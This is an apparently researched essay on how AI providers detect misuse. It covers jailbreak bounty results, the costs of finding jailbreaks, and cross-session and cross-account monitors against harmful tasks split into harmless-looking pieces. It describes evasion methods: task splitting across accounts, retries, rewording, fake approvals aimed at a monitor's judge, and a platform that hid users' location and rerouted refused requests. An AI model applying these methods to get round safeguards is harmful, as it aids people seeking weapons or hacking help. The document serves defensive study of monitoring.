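*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied a risk-adjusted version of Wald's test to 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts. The test raised six alerts across 83 yearly hospital records, compared with five in the state's public reports. A provider could score flags in the same way, counting another biology flag for less if it came from a virologist. But this adjustment would be less reliable than in hospitals, which have detailed information about their patients, because anyone can tell a chatbot that they are a virologist.

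Verified credentials make such claims more believable. Organisations applying to OpenAI's trusted access programme for less restricted help with biology must give verifiable details of their identity and affiliation and explain how they plan to use the models. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page offers separate verification programmes for life scientists and security teams. These programmes suit people whose employers can vouch for them, but they do much less for a student working alone, and a novelist has no credential to explain an interest in poisons.

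Credentials also can't establish what someone intends to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of biological research that led the company to ban accounts. All the people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not say that they meant any harm. In one case, a user asked for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The same research could help in developing a vaccine. Anthropic's classifier blocked every related exchange, but the company investigated further because the application both proposed this research and named a military research institute.

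The investigation found a platform that served dozens of life scientists and hid their location to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. Its developer had also set it up to send requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. This setup is much stronger evidence of persistence than a series of blocked biology questions, but it is evidence about the developer. The virologists using the platform may not have known how it handled refusals.

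Anthropic concludes from these cases that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in highly technical work, and that providers also need information about accounts and institutions. That information can also be misleading. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

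## Red-team tests and what they miss

The chance of finishing a misuse campaign depends on how often attempts succeed and how often they lead to detection. AI companies and outside researchers have measured success rates many times, but published tests rarely measure detection rates.

The usual method is red-teaming, in which hired or volunteer testers play the attacker. They try to make the model answer a list of harmful requests, often for a cash prize. The result may be the share of requests answered, the number of attempts or hours needed, or the money spent. Testers have the company's permission, so they don't risk arrest, and companies seldom ban them, because a banned tester can't find more weaknesses. In the survival formulas, red-teaming estimates *a* with *d* held close to zero.

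### Success rates

Even an attack's success rate is hard to measure. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that it depends on the number of tries. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries.

Success rates also depend on how the answers are judged. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model, 100 times each without any jailbreak. When they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, all 50 requests succeeded. When they used an AI judge that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were, the success rate was 50%. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

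OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose an attacker must complete ten steps, can retry each one, and has a 1% risk per attempt of being detected and permanently stopped. If the remaining 8.5% and 41% were the chances of success per attempt, the attacker would finish 33% of the time against Astra and 79% of the time against Sol.

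### Attempts and hours per break

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to get past the classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet and make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying over a week, in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works across a whole set of harmful requests. The four shared $55,000 in prizes.

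Anthropic acknowledges that the challenge was easier than real misuse in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on its normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them. The average participant had almost 900 chats. If each chat had carried a 0.1% risk of a ban, about 41% of people would have reached that number without being banned, and at 1% almost nobody would have.

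Anthropic's later bounties paid up to $35,000 for a jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the results for four versions of the safeguards. It counts a break as serious if one jailbreak gets answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons of mass destruction, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version of the safeguards | Queries | Serious breaks | Queries per break |
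|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| One check on the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| Cheap check first, stronger check if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |
| Same, but also reading the model's activations | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 |

The last figure is based on a single break, so the data would fit anything from about 36,000 to several million queries per break. The bounty results may also understate what skilled attackers can do. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

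These results also give a rough idea of how visible the search for a jailbreak is. Cunningham and colleagues counted only testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers, to leave out people using the programme for something else. The 198,000 queries in the last test must therefore have included at least 9,900 refused ones. By comparison, the refusal rate in a month-long trial on ordinary traffic was 0.05%.

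The tester who found the one serious break needed 30 hours. At the testers' average pace, that would be about 3,400 queries and at least 170 blocks. If the tester had lost an account after every five blocks, the search would have used up more than 30 accounts. If each query had instead carried a 0.1% risk of detection that ended the attempt, the tester would have had about a 3% chance of completing that many queries.

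An attacker runs all these risks before getting any useful help. Once a jailbreak works, the chance of success per attempt may jump from almost zero to nearly 100%, so a constant *a* describes this kind of campaign poorly. The search for a jailbreak is probably the provider's best opportunity to catch the attacker, unless the attacker copies someone else's. One automated attack took 660,000 queries to develop, and according to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), the flags it raises would lead to bans on a range of systems under realistic conditions.

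Hours per break can mislead because they often leave out the testers who failed. The 30 hours above is the time one successful tester spent, while all the testers together spent about 1,736 hours. Hours per break also depend on the testers' skill. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses expert testers, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The time these experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours between two leading systems released six months apart. Other subjects are often less well protected. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) gave 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

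In 2026, AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cybersecurity requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. But people can disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes how a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the earlier Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak.

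At least one bounty treats a flag as a failure. OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would make GPT-5.5 answer five biology questions "without prompting moderation", according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). The condition seems to apply only to the winning prompt, so testers could presumably set off many flags while developing it. To estimate d, OpenAI would have to record flags from the first attempt onward and ban testers under the same rules as customers. Greenblatt's proposed test of bioterrorism safeguards comes closer to estimating d, since the provider passes only if it is very likely to catch the testers.

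### What a jailbreak costs

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable jailbreak. In July 2026, the team, from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested 1,000 randomly generated jailbreaks and 500 designed with expert guidance. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

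Finding one by random search cost an average of about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They are 95% confident that finding one, if it exists, would cost at least $14,200 in any given field.

Timm and colleagues calculated the cost by multiplying the price of one request by the number of jailbreaks the attacker tries and the number of requests spent on each. They assumed that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, tries each jailbreak on eight requests and tests the promising ones on about 100. They left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which may be why they found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 when AISI's experts had found one in six hours. OpenAI's updates may also be part of the reason.

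The formula has no term for flags or bans. To include them, Timm and colleagues would need to know how often a request raises a flag, how many flags lead to a ban and how much a new account costs. Replacing banned accounts could easily cost more than the requests. If the search on Grok 4.5 used up ten accounts at $20 each, its cost would rise from $58 to $258.

An attacker can't pay to continue after final detection, so the estimate would need to include the probability of getting caught alongside the dollar figure. In FAR.AI's procedure, thoroughly testing a single promising jailbreak takes 103 requests. If each request carried a 1% risk of final detection, an attacker would complete that test only 36% of the time, though a real attacker might settle for a shorter test.

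Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, instead discount successes that took many calls to the model, because each call is another chance for the provider to notice. A failed attack scores 0, and a successful one scores

1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²,

where K is the number of calls after the first and N is the most that the attack is allowed. Immediate success scores 1, and success after using the full allowance scores 0.8.

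Menon and Cheng chose the 0.2 and did not measure how well any provider detects attacks. On three small open-weight models, an attack limited to 20 steps lost 20% of its score, while one limited to 250 steps lost only about 15%, because the formula compares K with each attack's own limit. If every call carried a 1% risk of detection, an attacker would remain undetected through 20 calls 82% of the time, but through 250 calls only 8% of the time.

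To account properly for detection, a score could multiply each success by (1 − d)^K, with d measured on a real service. It would also have to count the calls in failed attacks, which currently score 0 no matter how many flags they trigger.

### Counting a ban as lost time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) accounts for bans by converting them into time. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a set level. This one concerns a hypothetical company whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts only campaigns longer than two weeks.

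The company first asks experts to write harmful requests that represent the steps towards causing the harm. Testers then try to get the model to fulfill these requests, in any order and with any input they like. Each answer is graded from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an unguarded model's answer). For each tester, the company plots how many requests the model has fulfilled over time.

Banning testers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic, so the company lets them keep their accounts. Instead, it tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their record, which counts against them and gives them a reason to avoid bans.

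To estimate how long a misuser would take to replace a lost account, the company asks a separate team to get around its identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use. Suppose a tester fulfils ten requests in 40 hours and would have lost three accounts. If replacing each account takes eight hours, the company adds 24 hours, which brings the adjusted time for ten requests to 64 hours.

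The company combines the adjusted curves into E(r), the time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests. E(r) is a range of possible times with probabilities attached, since testers differ. The company then estimates the expected harm per year as

M × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

M is the number of campaigns per year, and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function p(t) gives the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) describes how much time different attackers are willing to invest. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. The company calculates the harm with and without its model available, and the difference is the harm the model adds.

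Safeguards reduce this harm by delaying attackers. A novice who makes Q requests per day to an unguarded model needs r/Q days to make r requests. With safeguards, reaching the same chance of success takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent getting past the safeguards. For example, suppose 50 requests at one per day give a 10% chance of success, and getting past the safeguards adds 30 days, for a total of 80. If 20% of novices would persist for 50 days but only 5% for 80, the safeguards stop three quarters of the novices who would have reached that 10% chance without them.

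The most important assumption for bans is that the model and its safeguards affect risk only by changing how long a campaign takes. This treats every ban as the loss of an account. The hypothetical company also reports the worst users to the police, but the formula leaves out the possibility that an arrest ends the campaign. M is also fixed, so the formula doesn't account for people who decide not to start because they fear arrest.

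Both omissions make the estimate more cautious. The company could include arrests by multiplying p(t) by the chance that the attacker is still free at time t. If investigators had a 5% chance of arresting the attacker each week, the attacker would have a 56% chance of still being free after an 80-day campaign.

Red-team tests could understate the risk if the testers are no more capable than typical novice attackers, if the requests don't represent what attackers would really ask, or if the team testing the identity checks misses the quickest ways around them. If attackers can buy a working account in ten minutes, the three bans in the example delay them by half an hour instead of 24 hours.

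Clymer and colleagues also assume that novices make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, make a fixed number of requests per day, and succeed or fail independently of one another. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a company can make every assumption cautious.

A published jailbreak would help many attackers at once, so Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to pass the limit. Their hypothetical company keeps testing after release and promises to fix any serious weakness or restrict access within a month, so it would act in time. Clymer and colleagues accept that a one-month response would be too slow for an attack that takes only days, and that the argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause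 serious harm.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They describe how to measure how long a ban delays a user, but don't report a measurement. A provider could get a rough estimate by checking how soon banned users return, though this would miss returning users it didn't recognise.

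## Experiments on monitoring across sessions and accounts

Red-team tests mostly show how often an attack works, but researchers who build monitors have to measure how many misuse campaigns a monitor catches, how early it catches them, and how many innocent users it disturbs. Many of their recent experiments concern task splitting, where the attacker combines the answers to several harmless-looking requests.

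A monitor that reads one conversation at a time has access to only one piece of a task split across sessions or accounts. A better classifier wouldn't help much, because the rest of the evidence is in other conversations.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) used hacking exercises to measure how much detection falls when an attack is spread across accounts. An ordinary monitor caught nearly every attempt when the attacker split an exercise into steps within a single conversation, but only about a fifth when the steps came from separate accounts. A weak model that solved none of ten hard exercises alone solved 37% of them by passing pieces of the work to GPT-5.2, which never received the overall goal.

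Splitting a harmful task across sessions can also reduce the number of refusals, which leaves the provider with fewer failures to record. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models two harmful tasks in three formats. The attack success rate was 18.7% when the attacker asked for everything at once, 26% when the attacker asked for one step at a time in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each step had its own session. Refusals also caused a smaller share of the failures in separate sessions. The format made little difference for two of the models.

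### One user's sessions

The simplest remedy is to keep a record for each user. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*) tested this with 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refuse and weak models usually get wrong. GPT-5 answered about 1% of them correctly when the attacker asked directly, and no ordinary jailbreak raised this above 19%. When a weak model broke each question into harmless-looking parts for GPT-5 and worked out the answer from the replies, the score rose to 45%, though guessing would explain some of that.

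Brown and colleagues compare detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen malicious item higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, reached 0.71 on single jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on single pieces of split tasks. Training it on examples of both attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76. The innocent items in this test were also about biology, so the subject alone did little to distinguish them from the malicious ones.

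Judging the user worked better than judging each request separately, but the results depended on which requests the monitor kept. If it keeps only the latest ones, a long run of harmless requests pushes out the earlier steps of a campaign. Brown and colleagues therefore scored every request and kept up to 30 of the most suspicious from histories of up to 400. A second model then read these together and decided whether the user was malicious.

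With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the smaller Llama Guard, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, even though that model had been trained on the attacks. The larger model was probably better at recognising how the requests fitted together.

This monitor's false positive rate still rose considerably with every judge when only a small share of an attacker's requests were malicious. An AUC of 0.86 might justify a closer look at an account, but hardly a ban, because so few users are attackers.

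Isak and Dressman instead keep a tally for each user. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a model reads the AI's answers and marks which components the user has obtained. These marks are permanent, so later harmless sessions can't lower the tally. The system flags the user once the tally covers a large enough part of any attack.

In 336 test cases, the tally caught 75.0% of attackers. A monitor that kept the 20 most suspicious messages caught 72.0%, and one that evaluated each session separately caught 44.6%. Roughly 95% of each monitor's flags were correct, but attackers were far more common in this test than on a real service. The tally's catch rate also fell less when the history contained many copies of one attack session. With 25 copies, it fell from 73% to 66%, while the 20-message monitor's rate fell from 59% to 43%.

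The tally covers only attacks that experts have listed in advance. It also counts what an attacker has obtained, so a refused request adds nothing. Some of the harmless cases in the test seem to have been unsuccessful attacks. A monitor has to record requests as well as answers if failed attempts are to count against an attacker.

### Linking requests from different accounts

A record for each user is of little use against an attacker with several accounts. The monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues published in May 2026 looks for related requests from all users while the traffic is still coming in. It handles each request in up to five steps:

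1. An ordinary monitor scores the request and its conversation from 0 to 1 for suspicion.
2. An embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The system compares these numbers with the centres of existing clusters, which are groups of related requests. It adds the request to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
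4. The system escalates the request if its own score is high but not high enough for an immediate refusal. It also escalates if the cluster already contains enough suspicious material from other sessions.
5. A language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow or refuse it.

The system adds up a cluster's highest scores to decide whether it needs review, so several moderate scores can trigger a review that none of them would trigger alone. This resembles Wald's running total, except that the evidence can come from accounts with no visible connection. The judge is also instructed to treat similar steps in several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session.

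Clustering keeps the monitor fast because the system compares each request with a limited number of cluster centres instead of every earlier conversation. Only escalated requests wait for the second model, and the added delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 split hacking tasks hidden in harmless traffic from coding and web-browsing agents. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. They compared it with a standard monitor that reads one conversation at a time. Both monitors used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, so a provider using a current model might get better results from either.

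| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100, looser thresholds | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100, looser thresholds | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Combining evidence across accounts clearly helped, although Brown and colleagues found that the advantage shrinks when the volume of harmless traffic is very large. The number of wrongful refusals is a bigger problem. In a stream with 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 1.47% means about 400 wrongful refusals, more than the number of harmful conversations.

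The new monitor also detected campaigns sooner. With the looser thresholds, a measure of its slowest detections was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. Part of this difference arises because the new monitor caught more campaigns, and a missed campaign counts at its full length.

Counting a campaign as caught after a single refusal is generous, because the attacker can continue unless the provider investigates and acts against the accounts involved. The clusters could help investigators by listing the accounts that sent related requests.

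### Six red-teamers and 1,159 user IDs

Six red-teamers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions, using 1,159 user IDs (nearly 200 per red-teamer). Unlike a real attacker, they could look up the suspicion score and cluster of each request and erase the monitor's memory of their own attempts.

The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. This was true of split tasks, and Brown and colleagues were surprised to find that it was also true of ordinary jailbreaks. The testers reused variants of earlier attempts, even after switching to a new user ID, so the judge could compare a new attempt with several similar ones. Earlier activity in the same conversation made less difference. The flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens (words or parts of words) and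 then levelled off.

This is the most direct experimental evidence that failed attempts can count against an attacker, even one who changes accounts. The risk of detection per attempt may therefore rise during a campaign. An attacker who makes 200 attempts at a constant risk of 0.1% has an 82% chance of avoiding detection throughout. If the risk instead rose steadily from 0.1% on the first attempt to 1% on the last, the chance would be 33%.

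Nobody assigned the amount of earlier activity at random, so the testers who left the most related material may also have used the most recognisable attacks. The comparison covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether a fuller memory also made the monitor harsher on innocent people doing similar work.

The red-teamers exposed two faults in the monitor. Requests from the same attack sometimes ended up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous material also stayed in memory too long and caused false positives. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to check several related clusters for each request and to remove duplicates from its memory. Some testers tried to deceive the judge with fake approvals, and the monitor detected this in 528 of 644 sessions. Brown and colleagues still expect that an attacker who works hard at hiding could complete part of a task.

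Attackers outside the laboratory reuse material too. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks from public collections covering February to December 2023. A detector trained only on the first month's examples missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining the detector weekly on its own verdicts, without new human labels, cut the share it missed from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Such retraining can only work if new jailbreaks resemble earlier ones.

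However, these jailbreaks circulated on public websites, so much of their similarity probably comes from people copying one another. A cluster of similar jailbreaks might come from one persistent attacker or from fifty curious people who found the same post. The similarity would justify blocking further copies, but not treating all the accounts as one campaign.

### Monitoring without account data

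In *TwinGate* (April 2026), Sun, Li and colleagues go further and assume that the provider has no reliable information about who sent a request, so their monitor relies entirely on the text. They trained a small model on thousands of split tasks to place pieces of the same harmful goal close together, even if their wording and subjects differ. TwinGate blocks a new request if it lands close enough to an earlier one.

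This could easily block popular harmless questions, since many people ask nearly the same thing. So a second model first checks whether the request closely matches an earlier one in ordinary meaning. If it does, TwinGate repeats the decision it made for that request.

TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of the split tasks whose harmful goals were not in its training data, while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. The first block came at request 2.65 on average, so the attacker typically got one or two answers before it. Sun and colleagues also tried requiring more than one matching earlier request, which would put more evidence behind each block. The share of tasks caught fell from 77% to 73% when two matches were required, and to 51% when three were required.

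TwinGate did better against an automated attacker that made repeated attempts than it did in the main test, where it missed nearly a quarter of the prepared tasks. The attacker succeeded 99% of the time with no defence and about 9% of the time against TwinGate. Sun and colleagues attribute the better result to TwinGate storing the failed attempts, which gave it more examples of the attacker's goal and made later pieces easier to recognise.

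They inferred this from the gap between the two results and did not report a test with the failures erased. But the attacker's success rate also did not rise meaningfully with more attempts. If failed attempts had no consequences, it should have approached 100%.

Rewording every request raised the success rate to 16%, and an attacker with a full copy of TwinGate reached 18%. These are good results for the defender, but stateful defences have a poor record. Researchers first built them for image classifiers, comparing each new image with earlier ones to spot the many similar queries that an attack needs. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues recount that an attack tailored to the defence defeated even an improved version with adaptive thresholds.

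In a harder test, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that neither TwinGate nor an adaptation of the May 2026 monitor with a small judge stopped attacks while keeping wrongful blocks within strict limits.

Memory also limits how far back TwinGate can look. One of the graphics processors in the test could store about 6 million earlier requests, or about an hour of traffic at TwinGate's top speed of 1,700 requests per second. A provider can add hardware, and TwinGate kept most of its accuracy with room for only a quarter of the traffic by merging similar old requests. An attacker who waits weeks between steps would still be hard to catch unless the provider stores requests for that long.

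In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (August 2026), Liao, Wang and colleagues use a small search model to find earlier requests that probably serve the same hidden goal as each new one. A second language model, the judge, then reads them together and decides whether to raise a flag. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, this caught 49.5% of harmful requests when the search supplied one earlier request and 76.5% when it supplied five. The share of flags that were correct fell only slightly, from 93% to 91%.

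Better search might not improve detection much. When Liao and colleagues gave the same judge five requests that actually belonged to the same task, it caught 77.5% of harmful requests. A larger judge, Qwen3 14B, produced fewer false positives but caught only 58.5% of harmful requests with the same search model.

Liao and colleagues also hid the pieces of split tasks among 50,000 real queries from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Given one piece, the search model ranked another piece of the same task first 95.7% of the time. Adding the pieces of 24 other tasks reduced this to 91.0%, and adding five similar-looking requests from other tasks for each piece reduced it to 77.2%. With both additions, the search models tested found the right match for 51% to 62% of the pieces of harmful tasks, compared with 88% to 96% for harmless tasks.

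A large amount of unrelated traffic may be less of a problem for monitoring than a modest number of people asking similar questions for other reasons.

### Simulated traffic and real users

The harmless traffic in the May 2026 experiment came mainly from ordinary programming and web tasks. A real provider also has customers who test network security for a living, and a cluster of hacking requests on its service might come mostly from them. The false positive rate for these customers could be much higher than the measured 1.47%, even if that figure is about right for everyone else.

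The attackers in these experiments were also artificial. Automated systems produced most of the split tasks, and the human red-teamers were trying to break a monitor rather than commit a crime. Real campaigns can leave evidence in separate sessions, as Anthropic found when it reconstructed a 2025 espionage campaign. But a few known cases aren't enough to estimate how often attackers reuse their requests, or how many avoid doing so. Sun, Zhao and colleagues point out that public collections of conversations don't identify which users combine their answers or which accounts are linked.

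The experiments also did not measure what happens after a ban. No attacker had to pay for a replacement account, wait for a new identity check or decide whether to give up. The results therefore help estimate how often a monitor reacts to an attack, but they don't show whether that reaction ends the campaign.

Only providers have the records needed to fill these gaps. Piet and colleagues wrote that testing on providers' traffic would be most accurate but that privacy restrictions rule it out. Liao and colleagues also had no access to such logs. A provider could run one of these monitors silently on its service, have staff review a sample of the flags, and publish the error rates without releasing any conversations.

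## Limits when accounts cannot be linked

A monitor that compares requests across accounts can catch a split task if the pieces resemble one another and few innocent people ask for the same things. Otherwise, the provider needs to know which accounts are linked. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (August 2026), Sun and colleagues proved how little protection any monitor can offer without that knowledge.

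In one scenario, the provider's model refuses a harmful task when someone asks for it directly. An attacker has a weaker model that can't do the task alone but can divide it into pieces. The provider's model would answer each piece on its own, and innocent people ask for the same pieces. The provider has every past and present request and knows which account sent it, but it doesn't know who combines the answers, because that happens on the attacker's own computer.

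### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose a task has three pieces, and three new accounts each ask for a different one. In one case, an attacker controls all three accounts and combines the answers. In the other, the accounts belong to three strangers who each use their answer for an ordinary purpose. The provider's records are identical in both cases, including the wording and order of the requests.

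A monitor that relies on these records must make the same decisions in both worlds. If it allows all three requests, the attack succeeds in the first world and nothing bad happens in the second. If it blocks one, it stops the attacker in the first world but turns away an innocent person in the second.

Better text analysis doesn't solve this problem, because anything the monitor calculates from the requests, such as a suspicion score or a draft answer, would be the same in both worlds. This holds even if the monitor correctly identifies which piece each request provides. The provider needs information from another source, such as proof of who the users are or evidence of what they did with the answers.

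### The cost of blocking one piece

The attacker needs every piece, so the provider only has to block one. The provider refuses the fewest innocent requests by blocking the piece that innocent users request least. If innocent users request A 40 times during a campaign, B 25 times and C ten times, blocking every request for C stops the attack and refuses ten innocent requests.

If that is too many, the provider can block C only some of the time. The attacker's request for C looks just like the ten innocent ones, so a monitor with a 30% chance of blocking it will also block three of the ten on average. The attacker then succeeds 70% of the time. If the attacker gets one attempt at each piece, the lowest success rate that any monitor can guarantee across all tasks is

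attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D).

B is the number of innocent requests that the provider expects to block during one campaign, counting only requests for the same pieces the attacker asks for. To find D, the provider counts the innocent requests for the least requested piece of each harmful task it wants to prevent, then adds up these counts. In the example, D = 10 and B = 3. If the provider also had to prevent a second task whose least requested piece had 20 innocent requests, D would be 30, and blocking three innocent requests would leave attack success at 90%.

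A monitor can reach this limit by making one random choice per campaign. With probability B/D, it blocks every request for the chosen piece of each task, and otherwise nothing. The formula assumes that no two tasks share a piece. Sharing helps the defender because one block can disrupt several tasks, but in Sun and colleagues' data it reduced the blocking needed for full protection by only about a quarter, even when 80% of the pieces were shared.

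### Regulars and newcomers

The formula also assumes that the attacker's accounts look the same as innocent ones, but sometimes they look different. Suppose the only innocent users who need piece C are a security team that asks for it every week from the same account. An attacker with a new account would then stand out. The provider can block the first request for C from any account it hasn't seen before, which inconveniences the team only once.

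Sun and colleagues calculated how many innocent requests a provider would have to block to stop every attack, using 91 tasks and 11,393 matching innocent requests. If all the innocent requests for a piece of a task come from one recognisable group of regulars, the provider must block 0.80% of the matching requests, which is 91 requests, or one per task. If every innocent request comes from an account that also looks new, it must block 17.54%, or 1,998 requests. A provider willing to block 1% of matching requests could therefore stop every attack in the first case but only about 6% in the second.

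Real users probably fall in between. Sun and colleagues tried 800 random ways of grouping the innocent requests, again with 1% blocked. The median attack success rate was 80%, and 90% of the results were between 36% and 91%.

### What retries change

Retries make attacks more likely to succeed, even against a service full of recognisable regular users. If the provider can block at most 1% of matching innocent requests, attack success against such a service rises from zero with one attempt per piece to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

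To keep a piece from a persistent attacker, the provider has to block every attempt. But innocent people also retry after a block, so each one adds several blocked requests to the total. By Sun and colleagues' formula, full protection in the good case requires blocking 0.80% of requests if everyone tries once, about 1.6% if they try up to twice, and about 11% if they try up to sixteen times.

The size of this effect depends on what the provider counts. Someone who gets sixteen refusals could count as one frustrated user rather than sixteen blocked requests. If the provider counts only the innocent users who never get an answer, the formula gives the same attack success rate no matter how many times people retry.

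Monitors that a provider could build may also block one version of a request and allow another. In a check of whether any monitor could do well on the benchmark, one monitor let 9% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and another let none through. When the attacker could retry each piece of an attack once, about 99% of attacks succeeded against both. Immediate allow-or-block decisions also help the attacker learn what gets through, while the provider doesn't learn whether a block was justified.

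### Ten policies on 91 tasks

The benchmark contains 91 programming tasks with an unauthorised purpose, divided into 365 pieces. Two commercial models refused these tasks when asked directly. Sun and colleagues ran tests to confirm that answers to the matching innocent requests provided the same working functions as answers to the attacker's requests.

The study compared ten policies: no defence, eight monitors that a provider could build, and one monitor given perfect information about which piece each request supplies. Each policy could block at most 1% of matching innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

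None of the policies stopped the attacks within these limits. In the main test, with one attempt per piece, the best policy still let 97.6% of attacks succeed. On kinds of task new to the monitors, at least 99% of attacks succeeded with one attempt, and all succeeded with two.

Perfect information about the pieces was also not enough for a monitor to stop attacks without blocking innocent requests. With a single record for the whole service, the monitor stopped every attack but blocked about 22% of matching innocent requests, because it combined requests from unrelated people. With a separate record for each account, it blocked no innocent requests but stopped no attacks. A monitor that was also given the identity of whoever would combine the answers could stop every attack without blocking any innocent requests.

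Some of this follows from the benchmark's design. Sun and colleagues rotated which of the matching requests counted as the attacker's, so a monitor couldn't pick it out by its wording. This tests the theorem fairly, but it can't show how closely real attackers' requests resemble innocent ones.

The 22% would also be a much smaller share of a whole service's traffic. In one simulated mix, matching requests made up only 0.06% of innocent traffic, so a monitor with perfect knowledge could stop every attack while blocking about 0.016% of all innocent requests. Sun and colleagues warn that measuring blocks against all innocent traffic can understate how much a monitor disrupts innocent users. Most of the blocks would fall on a small group, such as security engineers, which might be acceptable if these people had another way to get help.

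### When traces don't accumulate

Sun and colleagues count the retries and new identities an attacker uses, typically about 3.5 accounts per task on the unfamiliar tasks, but their model assigns them no cost. It also assumes that nobody reports or arrests the attacker. This corresponds to d = 0 in the survival formula, where a persistent attacker always finishes eventually. The provider still has a record of every failure, but each record belongs to an account the attacker no longer needs.

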